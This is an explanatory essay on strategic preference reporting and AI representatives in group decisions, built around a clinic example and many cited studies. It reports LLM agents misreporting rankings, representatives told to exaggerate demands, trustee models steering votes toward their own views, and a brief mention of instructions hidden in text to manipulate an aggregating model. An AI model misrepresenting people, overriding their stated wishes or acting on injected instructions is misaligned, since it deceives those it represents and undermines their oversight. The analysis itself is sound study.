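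*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how far people exaggerate when a group averages its members' numbers. Suppose the clinic must decide how many days to keep patients' messages, from 0 to 30. Ana wants 3, Ben wants 12 and Chen wants 24, so honest reports would average 13. The reports stop changing only when Ana says 0, Ben says 6 and Chen says 30. The average is then 12, and nobody can bring it closer to what they want by changing only their own number. Li and colleagues prove that if everyone wants a different result, all but at most one person will end up at a limit of the scale. The exception gets exactly the result they want, but usually has to misreport too, as Ben does here. People can reach this point without knowing what the others want, by adjusting one at a time to the latest reports, so a clinic should not display a running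 average.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that people become strategic in their feedback once they understand how it will count. Keeping the rule secret might therefore reduce exaggeration, but then Ana, Ben and Chen could not choose the rule themselves or check the result.

### Rescaling everyone's scores

Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 10 would stop anyone from gaining by widening their range, but it would also erase the difference between Ana's 10-point gap and Ben's and Chen's 2-point gaps, which the clinic held the interviews to find. Ben's honest 4, 5 and 6 would become 0, 5 and 10, exactly what he reported when he was exaggerating. Chen's scores would also become 0, 5 and 10, and "always" would win.

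Other ways of rescaling the same honest scores lead to other results:

| Rescaling | Never (X) | Ask first (M) | Always (Y) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's scores run from 0 to 10 | 10 | 17 | 20 | Y |
| Each person's highest score becomes 10 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 20 | M |
| Each person's scores add up to 10 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 8.2 | X |

The last method looks best here, but it is easy to exploit. If Ben put all 10 of his points on "always", that option would win with 14.2 points to 8.4 for "never". Ana could also exploit the first method by raising "ask first" to 10, which would tie it with "always".

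Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, prove that the same problem arises when several groups, such as hospitals in one city with different specialties, share the training of one language model. Each group submits a reward model, which scores every possible output. The provider then trains the language model to maximize the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The provider also rescales each group's scores so that they either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1.

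A group that likes every output at least a little, but some more than others, can always do better by understating how much it likes its least favorite, whatever the other groups report. If its lowest score is already 0, it can't do this, but Sun and colleagues show that some other misreport would very probably help it. Only a group that likes all outputs equally has nothing to gain from misreporting. The incentive is more constant here than in the clinic, where a small exaggeration has no effect unless it changes the winner. A language model produces each output with some probability, so even a small lie shifts the probabilities a little.

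### Why a better voting rule won't solve the problem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains why a cleverer rule wouldn't solve the clinic's problem. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version of the theorem. If a voting rule leaves nothing to chance, at least three options can win, and no single voter always gets their way, then there is some situation in which a voter gets a better result by misreporting their preferences.

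The theorem is about rankings, but it also limits rules that use scores. Suppose that, with all other reports unchanged, a rule picked "ask first" if Ana scored that option at 7 and "never" if she scored "ask first" at 5. If her true score were 7, she would report 5, because "never" is her favorite at either score. To remove her reason to lie, the rule would have to pick the same policy in both cases. The same argument applies to any two sets of scores that put the options in the same order. A rule that gives nobody a reason to exaggerate must therefore use only the ranking implied by the scores, so the theorem applies to it.

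Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the theorem to prove a limit on training models from people's comparisons. If k people give feedback, any method that gives them no reason to lie will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. Existing methods aim for the best average, but in the worst case one person can ruin the result for everyone by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

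Some rules for narrower problems give people no reason to lie. If the clinic used the median instead of the average to decide how long to keep messages, the answer would be 12 days, and Ana could not lower it by saying 0 instead of 3. The median prevents this kind of manipulation when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to the weights that each person's feedback implies for each feature. With their method, people can gain little by lying, provided that the model can combine the features freely.

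The clinic's three policies also lie along a line, from "never" to "always". But the median of the three favorites is "always", the same result as majority rule, with a total utility of 11. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies other honest rules, including random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and adopts their favorite. Nobody gains by lying, since a report counts only if its author is picked. In the clinic, the expected total would be 13, and "ask first" could never win because it is nobody's favorite. All these rules remove the incentive to lie, but they do so by ignoring how much people care.

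### Making exaggeration expensive

Payments can discourage exaggeration, because people who exaggerate can then lose more than they gain. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose the clinic's points have a fixed price in money. Without Ana, "always" would win, which is worth 11 points in total to Ben and Chen. With her, "never" wins, which is worth 7 to them, so she pays the price of 4 points. Ben and Chen pay nothing, because "never" would still win if either one were absent.

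If Ben exaggerates to get "ask first", he reduces the others' total from 13 to 11, so he pays 2 points for a policy that is only 1 point better for him. Reporting honestly is now his best choice, whatever the others report. Sun and colleagues adapt these payments to the shared training of a language model and show that they restore honest reporting there too.

The scheme would still be a poor fit for the clinic. Ana would have to pay to keep her father from seeing her messages, and such charges would burden poorer patients most. The scheme also fails if people coordinate. If Ben and Chen both report 10 for "always" and 0 for everything else, "always" wins and neither pays, because neither report alone appears to make the others worse off.

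Ben could also exaggerate facts that matter to everyone's view of the policies, for example by saying that worried relatives take up two hours of every shift. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies people who have private knowledge about such facts and about their own preferences. It proves that payments based only on people's reports can't always secure the best result, but that payments also based on data collected after the decision can, if the data eventually reveal the truth. The clinic could use this idea even without payments by logging relatives' calls for a month and comparing the log with Ben's claim.

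A budget of votes avoids money. In quadratic voting, each person receives a number of credits, and casting V votes costs V² credits. One vote costs 1 credit and ten votes cost 100, with the tenth alone costing 19. Suppose each vote has a probability p of changing the result, the change would be worth u points to the voter, and a saved credit is worth 1 point. V votes then bring an expected benefit of p × u × V at a cost of V², so the best number of votes is:

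V = p × u / 2

Ana has 10 points at stake between "never" and "always", and Ben has 2, so she buys five times as many votes as he does. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) recounts a proof by Lalley and Weyl that only this pricing makes votes proportional to stakes in general, if voters treat p as fixed.

That condition is plausible for thousands of patients but not for three people. The credits must also have another use, because if the clinic handed out 100 credits for this decision alone, everyone would spend them all, and a vote between "never" and "always" would become majority rule again. The clinic would do better to spread the budget over all the decisions it expects to make in a year.

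Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to fake accounts, because someone with 100 credits can cast 10 votes from one account but 20 by splitting the credits among four. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that AI agents make extra accounts easy to create. A clinic that knows its patients can limit each of them to one account, but an open online consultation may not be able to. The paper also cites evidence that quadratic voting is more vulnerable to bribery than voting in which every vote costs the same number of credits.

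Peer prediction, by contrast, rewards people for what they write. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, developed a version for reviews of research papers and restaurants. A language model reads one person's review and estimates how probable a second person's review of the same item is. The more the first review helps the model predict the second, the higher the first reviewer's reward. A refined version counts only how much the review improves on a prediction made from a summary of the item, so reviewers can't earn much by repeating the summary. If the model predicts well and other reviewers are honest and careful, a reviewer does approximately best by being honest and careful too.

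In tests on reviews from a machine learning conference, replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and replacing it with one by GPT-3.5 lowered it further. But the method relies on two people having seen the same thing. It could reward two nurses for accurately reporting how often relatives call. If the clinic used it to ask Ana about her feelings toward her father, it would pay her less for telling the truth than for saying what most patients say.

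### When AI representatives do the arguing

Strategic reporting takes effort, which may be one reason people are often honest. An AI representative, an agent that speaks, ranks or votes for a person in a joint decision, could remove that effort. If Ben scores three policies with whole numbers from 0 to 10, he has only 1,331 possible reports. If his representative had or could estimate the other people's scores, it could try every possible report in an instant.

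Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a test of whether language models can find such reports unaided. It has 600 small elections under five voting rules, and in half of them one voter could gain by voting insincerely. A program finds the best ballot by checking every possible one. The paper reports baselines but no results for language models. A randomly chosen ballot improves the result for the voter in 22% of the elections where an improvement is possible, so a model would have to beat that to show any skill.

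Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings in simulated markets, for instance as job seekers ranking companies. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made lying as easy as possible. Under two of the matching rules, they reported honestly much more often than people had in similar experiments. Under one of those rules, only 45 to 55% of people had been honest, although lying could not help them.

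But the agents were not honest for the reasons theory suggests. Under another rule that makes lying pointless, honest rankings always lead to an efficient result, meaning no job seeker could do better without another doing worse. In some of the job markets, fewer than half the results were efficient, so agents must have misreported when they had nothing to gain. A clinic that lets patients send representatives can't assume the representatives will be honest just because the rule rewards honesty.

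Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested which instructions make a representative more influential in a discussion. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, ran 5,947 discussions among representatives of simulated people. In each one, five representatives argued about how to divide a budget among four priorities, such as different ways of protecting privacy from AI. Another language model drafted a budget after each round and revised it in response to the next. The measure of influence was how close the final budget came to what the simulated person wanted:

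similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |person's percentage − group's percentage|

If someone wants 60, 20, 10 and 10%, and the group settles on 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

The simulated people gave their representatives randomly chosen instructions. Representatives had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or demanded specific percentages. Speaking later in each round also increased their influence, but arguing more analytically did not. Representatives based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least.

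Some representatives, instructed to exaggerate, waited for the first draft and then demanded more than the person wanted. For example, if the person wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, they asked for 100%. Exaggerating gained them more influence than giving no numbers, but less than stating the true numbers. In a repeat of the experiment that used only Gemini models, the gains were 2.1 points for exaggerated numbers and 2.5 for true ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

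This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that exaggeration is harmless. If the group had averaged five demands, one member could have raised the result by 8 percentage points by asking for 100% instead of 60%. The model that drafted the budget could weigh the arguments instead of averaging the numbers, which may have reduced the effect of extreme demands. The exaggerators also didn't state their numbers until there was a draft, so they may have missed the chance to influence it.

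The discussion also rewarded long messages and stubbornness, which have nothing to do with how much a person cares. In the Gemini experiment, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to what a person wanted when they had a representative in the group than when they didn't. Every extra 10 words per message added 0.36 points, and every step down a ten-point scale of cooperation added 0.34. Going from 10 to 100 words would therefore add about 3 points, as would going from the most cooperative setting to the least. If Ben's representative is long-winded and stubborn and Ana's is brief and polite, Ben could gain influence without exaggerating any preference. A clinic could limit the length of messages and rotate the speaking order, but stubbornness is harder to regulate. Among 746 people who tried the system in a separate experiment, 80% were at least moderately worried about this sort of manipulation.

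Participants may also hide instructions in their text to try to manipulate the model that combines everyone's views. Gudiño-Rosero studies this threat using data from a British deliberation.

### Overstatement or strong feeling?

Anthis and colleagues did not test whether anyone could tell the exaggerated demands from the sincere ones. An interviewing model could at least check whether Ben's answers are consistent. He says that "always" is 10 points better for him than "never", and that an extra hour of paperwork is 4 points worse for him than none. He should therefore accept up to two and a half hours of paperwork to get "always". If he refuses even 45 minutes, his answers contradict each other.

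This would catch Ben only if he hadn't prepared. He never has to do the imaginary paperwork, and a chatbot could tell him beforehand which answers would be consistent. Contradictions are also weak evidence of lying, because honest people contradict themselves too. Participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues did so even though they had nothing to gain by it.

Even a fairly good detector would flag many honest people. Suppose 10 of 100 patients overstate their preferences, and the interviewing model flags 8 of them, along with 9 of the 90 honest patients. More than half of the 17 flagged patients would be honest. The honest patients it flags would probably include many of the most emphatic ones. Ana's honest scores of 10 and 0 are as extreme as Ben's false ones, and someone who was exaggerating might also say "my father must not find out anything". If the clinic halved her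 scores on suspicion, "ask first" would replace "never" as the option with the highest total, and she would lose the policy she wanted because she had described her feelings accurately.

The same suspicion could fall on a patient who is in distress, is speaking a second language, or has learned from years of being ignored to put things forcefully. The interviewing model should therefore never lower a score because of a person's tone. When a person's answers conflict, it should ask them about the conflict, and it should apply the same checks to everyone.

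The most useful answer to check is one that a person could gain by falsifying. Under the sum, Ben can turn "never" into "ask first" by claiming to prefer it by more than 2 points, which for him is equivalent to half an hour of paperwork. The model can ask whether he would do that paperwork to get "ask first", and the clinic can hold him to it if his answer decides the result. He really prefers "ask first" by only 1 point, so he would lose more by lying than he would gain. The half hour equals the 2 points that the payment scheme would have charged him. By the same logic, though, Ana would owe 4 points for keeping her messages private, and if the clinic excuses her, it has to take her word for how much she minds.

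## Whether simulated voices can replace participation

Suppose the clinic has tried for weeks to reach Chen and has to decide with only Ana's and Ben's answers. "Never" would win under both the utilitarian sum, by 14 to 12, and the Nash product, by 40 to 35. With Chen's scores included, "ask first" would win under the Nash product, by 140 to 120. Leaving Chen out is itself a choice to set Chen's weight at zero, and under the Nash product it changes which policy wins.

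The clinic could have a language model answer for Chen. Such simulations are often inaccurate, but even a perfect one would not settle whether the clinic may use it instead of asking Chen.

### Counting people who don't take part

Few people take part in most of the decisions that affect them, which gives small, motivated groups disproportionate influence. When the fund company Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible signed up. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns the investor's preferences, votes, explains its votes and accepts corrections. For most investors, the realistic alternative is a fund manager who votes without knowing what they want.

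Other discussions are too technical for most people, or involve information that a company or government can't make public. Anthis and colleagues argue that AI representatives could take part in these, and in many more discussions than a person has time for. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests they could attend state and even federal deliberations in the United States. It also describes a more modest version, in which an agent's only job is to tell people when lawmakers are discussing something that matters to them.

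Representatives could also fill in for people who usually vote but miss a round. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. In the study, artificial delegates learn how residents vote and replace those who are absent, so that a series of decisions stays fair to everyone.

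These are good reasons to put some number in Chen's column, but the number doesn't have to come from a simulation of Chen. The clinic could enter the average score from the relatives it reached, or ask one of them to speak for absent families. Chen has also said nothing about the policies, whereas the investors and residents would have given their delegates something to learn from.

### What makes someone a representative

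The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as making someone "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that theorists have traditionally looked for authorization and accountability in a representative. Authorization is the process that gives the representative the role, such as an election. Accountability can mean that representatives must explain what they did, or that the people they represent can punish them for it.

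Chen hasn't authorized the simulation and can't dismiss it. A language model can produce reasons for a score, but the clinic, not Chen, would read them. No one can usefully punish a model, although the clinic could hold the manager who relied on it responsible.

Pitkin thought that representatives can act without instructions on every point, but they must act in the interest of the people they represent, and those people must be able to judge for themselves and must not object. So Chen can be represented without being at the meeting. But the clinic can't infer anything from Chen's silence if Chen doesn't know that anyone is speaking in Chen's name.

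The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that people who hold no office, and never sought the role, can become informal representatives because an audience treats them as speaking for a group. By this reasoning, a simulated Chen would become a representative as soon as the clinic treated its scores as Chen's, however the clinic labeled the column. Salkin adds that treating someone as a representative doesn't authorize them to be one.

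### Delegates and trustees

Anyone who simulates Chen also has to decide whether the simulation should act as a delegate, who follows the expressed wishes of the people represented, or as a trustee, who uses independent judgment. Theorists associate the delegate view with James Madison. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment to follow their opinion would be betraying them.

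Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using four language models and 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for the voter in the near and distant future. One version combined the estimates like this:

U = α × short-term utility + (1 − α) × long-term utility

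The clinic's policy can depend on the weight α. Suppose a model estimates that "never" is worth 3 to Chen in the short term but 8 in the long term, because patients who trust the clinic will tell their families more on their own. It estimates that "ask first" is worth 4 in the short term and 5 in the long term. If only the short term counts, "ask first" has the higher Nash product, by 140 to 120. If both count equally, Chen's scores become 5.5 for "never" and 4.5 for "ask first", and "never" wins by 220 to 157.5.

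Where experts largely agree, giving more weight to the long term usually moved the votes toward the experts' view. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. On contested issues, the votes moved toward the answer each model gave when it wasn't playing a role. For GPT-4o, the share of votes matching that answer rose from 63% to 83%.

The change differed greatly by party. On contested issues, Republican voters' votes matched the models' own answers 62% of the time, up from 19%, while the match for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. Because the voters were invented, we can't tell from the study whose interests the trustees served. Human trustees also bring their own opinions, but voters can choose a trustee whose judgment they respect and later remove that person, and Chen could do neither. Experts don't agree on how much relatives should know, so if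 the clinic simulates Chen at all, it should simulate a delegate.

### What people lose when a model answers for them

People who take part in a decision can suggest new ideas as well as score the existing options. Ana's interviews gave the clinic two ideas that weren't in its table: asking for permission in private, and letting each patient name one person to contact. A model could have predicted all her original scores correctly without suggesting either. Participants can also hear from others and change their minds.

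*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Agnew and colleagues, who found that replacing research participants with language models conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. They also warn of "value lock-in", because a model reflects the attitudes in its training data at one point in time. If Chen became more private after an illness, a model trained earlier would not reflect the change.

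*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary case much like the clinic's. Diego is receiving treatment for depression, and his care team uses a model of him to test whether involving his family would help him or violate his trust. Diego says involving them would be harmful, but the model predicts that it would help. His therapist might then treat his disagreement as a symptom instead of a reason to correct the model. A person who can speak for himself could lose authority over what he wants in this way, even though the team meant to spare him a harmful experiment.

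Simulation can also shift power within an institution. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that simulation can make a dispute about values look like a technical question. Authority then moves toward the people who build and commission the model, because others can't examine its assumptions. If a relative told the clinic that Chen would value "ask first" at 4, Ana could ask why and challenge the answer, which would be much harder if the 4 came from a model.

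Supporters can reply that nobody is stopping Chen from attending, and that guardians speak for unconscious patients, who can't consent to it either. But a guardian can answer to a court, and to the patient after recovery. The clinic may also try less hard to find Chen if it has a cheap simulation. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that institutions may prefer simulation because real people are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which takes a hopeful view of AI representatives, predicts competitive pressure to replace people and argues that the law should protect their participation.

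### Taking part compared with sending a representative

To find out how people feel about being represented, Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans divide budgets for AI safety among four priorities. Each person tried three methods in random order. In the first, they debated directly with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then represented them in the debate. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget itself, based on that interview and four mock ones.

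At the end, people rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representatives and 6.1 for the single AI. Most preferred taking part themselves. The researchers report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

The satisfaction figure depends on which ratings the researchers use. The table gives each method's advantage over the single AI in standard deviations. The share of the gap closed is the first advantage divided by the second, calculated from the unrounded values.

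| Measure | Representative | Direct discussion | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, rated during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The difference in fairness between representatives and direct discussion could be due to chance, but the difference in satisfaction was too large for that. Poor representation doesn't seem to explain the gap in satisfaction. People generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and adjusting for their answers on this point barely reduced the gap. This supports the view that people value taking part for its own sake. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

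Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in direct discussion. No other humans took part, so the experiment didn't compare representatives with an ordinary meeting. When asked to imagine that comparison, people were evenly split.

People also changed their own preferred budgets, by 15.4 percentage points on average after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending a representative. People who send a representative therefore still seem to do much of the rethinking they would do in a direct discussion. However, some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice.

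The representatives may have had an easier job than they would in practice, since everyone had just explained their views to their agent. But the topics required no special training or secret information, so the experiment left out the situations where representatives should be most useful. Anthis and colleagues recommend using them to amplify human input, not to replace it. The ratings also come from people who knew they had a representative, so the clinic can't learn from them how Chen would feel about having one without knowing it.

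The results of delegation matter too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which agents played a group game on people's behalf. Most participants said they would rather have played the game themselves, possibly because the agents' play left some of them with much more than others. But the review also cites bargaining games in which people acted more fairly when they played through a programmed agent.

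### Accepting an unwelcome decision

If the clinic chooses "never", it will need Ben to follow the policy he likes least. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that goes against them "losers' consent". Fulay and colleagues at MIT, whose voice interviews about employment policy were mentioned earlier, tested what might increase it.

In the experiment, 181 people voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and each time saw a simulated decision that went against them. About half had first explored a display of other participants' views, with short life stories and recordings from their interviews. On average, they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes.

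The display increased people's trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations and their sense of understanding them by 0.77. Its effect on their willingness to abide by the decisions was smaller and less certain (0.34), and it had no clear effect on their support for the policies.

The interviews made people feel more heard (by 0.51 standard deviations) but did not clearly increase their trust. The display also had a smaller effect on trust among people who had been interviewed. The researchers suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. The clinic therefore can't assume that Ben will accept "never" just because somebody listened to him. With Ana's permission, it could also let him hear why she wants her father kept out.

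A simulated Chen could not help in the same way. One participant who hadn't seen the display wondered whether the other voters were real, and another believed the results only after hearing their own voice among the recordings. If Ben learned that a model had written Chen's story, he might well doubt Ana's too.

The experiment also gives a reason to be wary of using trust to measure legitimacy. People trusted the decisions more even though the researchers had decided the results in advance and chosen profiles whose average support matched those results. A clinic could produce the same effect by playing Ben only the recordings that favored its preferred policy.

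### Agents that deliberate while their users are away

Habermolt, described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), is a public website where AI agents already discuss issues on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It checks the open discussions at intervals the user has set and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. There it writes an opinion in the user's name, can propose a group statement and ranks all the proposed statements. The site then combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time, and shows the winner.

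Discussions can continue indefinitely. When an agent adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents update the ranking. A user can therefore have a recorded position on a statement that neither they nor their agent has considered. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 discussions.

Users can also ask their agent to interview them about a topic before it writes an opinion. Low and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between opinions in the same discussion, which averaged 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747).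 Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who ask for one may already have more distinctive views. Users might also agree with one another, but that would not easily explain the identical openings. The agents were probably filling gaps in their memories with what a language model would generate for anyone.

Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email shows them the recent action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

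The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The site could find out by showing users a random sample of their agents' opinions and asking whether they agree. It would still have to allow for the overtrust that Fell found among people who had helped build their own agents.

If a user corrects the agent's memory, its future opinions change, but earlier ones stay as they were unless the user finds and edits each of them, which takes more work the more discussions the agent has joined. The site also can't distinguish an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind. A clinic would need to, because a mistake is a reason to recalculate a past decision, while a new opinion may matter only for the next one.

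### Consent and the right to object

Luo and colleagues set three conditions for using simulations in policy. Decision-makers should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral findings, simulate people without their participation, or use a simulation that nobody is accountable for. Checking a model against historical records is not enough to meet the first condition, because those records can reflect discrimination. Later decision-makers may also treat a simulated result as established fact once it enters an official record.

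To satisfy the second condition, the clinic would need to let relatives help choose the situations to simulate, compare the model's answers with their own experience, and see the results in plain language in time to dispute them. Involving relatives this way would improve a simulation of hundreds of families, but a small clinic would then have little need for a simulation, since relatives who can check the model's answers can also give their own.

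For accountability, the clinic would record who ordered the simulation, who chose its assumptions and what it leaves out. Someone other than the person who ordered the simulation would test it, and relatives would have a formal way to challenge its use.

Bonagiri and colleagues would add separate permissions for collecting a person's data, modeling their mind, simulating their reactions, acting in their name and sharing the results. The clinic has none of these from Chen. A patient put Chen's details on a contact form for emergency calls, which is a different purpose from predicting Chen's opinions. Bonagiri and colleagues call a model built without a person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin". The term also covers models of "patients like Diego" if an institution uses them as evidence about Diego himself.

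Existing law may not cover this. European data protection law has safeguards for some decisions made solely by automated means, but a clinic manager who reads a simulated score and then chooses a policy has made the decision personally. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want people to have a right to know when someone is simulating them, to dispute the model's outputs about them, and to have the model retired where feasible. Chen could use these rights only after the clinic told Chen about the simulation, and the clinic could then ask Chen about the policies directly.

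### Four uses for a simulated Chen

How strict the conditions should be depends on what the clinic does with the simulated answers.

| Use | What the simulated answers affect | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | The questions that real relatives will answer | The relatives, by answering |
| Supplement | An estimate or argument shown beside real answers | Anyone taking part |
| Correctable delegate | A score or vote in Chen's name | Chen |
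| Full substitute | The policy itself | Nobody with Chen's authority |

Both sides should be able to accept simulated respondents as a way to rehearse a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to test a study's questions before real people answer them. Researchers read the simulated respondents' reasoning to check whether different groups would understand a question the same way. The clinic could test its questions on an invented relative, without using Chen's details.

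As a supplement, a simulated relative might suggest a problem that Ana and Ben hadn't considered. Opponents could accept this if the clinic labeled the suggestion clearly and nobody counted it as Chen's opinion. Supporters would probably also want the clinic to use an estimate for Chen, at least to see whether it affects the result.

Many people seem to want something like a correctable delegate for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 everyday and work tasks. In their written answers, they often wanted an AI agent to do much of the work while they kept some oversight or the final say. Before building their agents, all the participants in Fell's study preferred one that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Both sides could accept such a delegate for Chen if Chen had set it up, received a notice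 before each vote, and could have past votes recounted after a correction, but Chen would have to get in touch first.

The main disagreement is about whether simulated answers can fully replace a person's own. Under the utilitarian sum, the clinic doesn't have to settle this, because "never" wins both without Chen and with Chen's estimated scores of 3, 4 and 5. Under the Nash product, adding those estimates would overturn the result from the two people who answered. Opponents would say that a simulation must never have that power. Supporters would reply that Chen's interests don't count at all if the estimates are used only when they leave the result unchanged.

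Supporters and opponents could still agree on a procedure. If an estimate for Chen would change the result, the clinic must try again to get Chen's own answer, for example by asking the patient to pass on a message. If that fails, the clinic asks other relatives and enters their average, labeled as theirs. A named manager takes responsibility for using that average, and the policy expires after six months unless the clinic renews it. Supporters get a number above zero in Chen's column, and opponents get a number that comes from real people and that Chen can replace. Suppose the relatives' average matches the estimates, so the clinic adopts "ask first". If Chen calls in the third month and values both "never" and "ask first" at 3, the clinic enters those scores instead, and "never" wins by 120 to 105.
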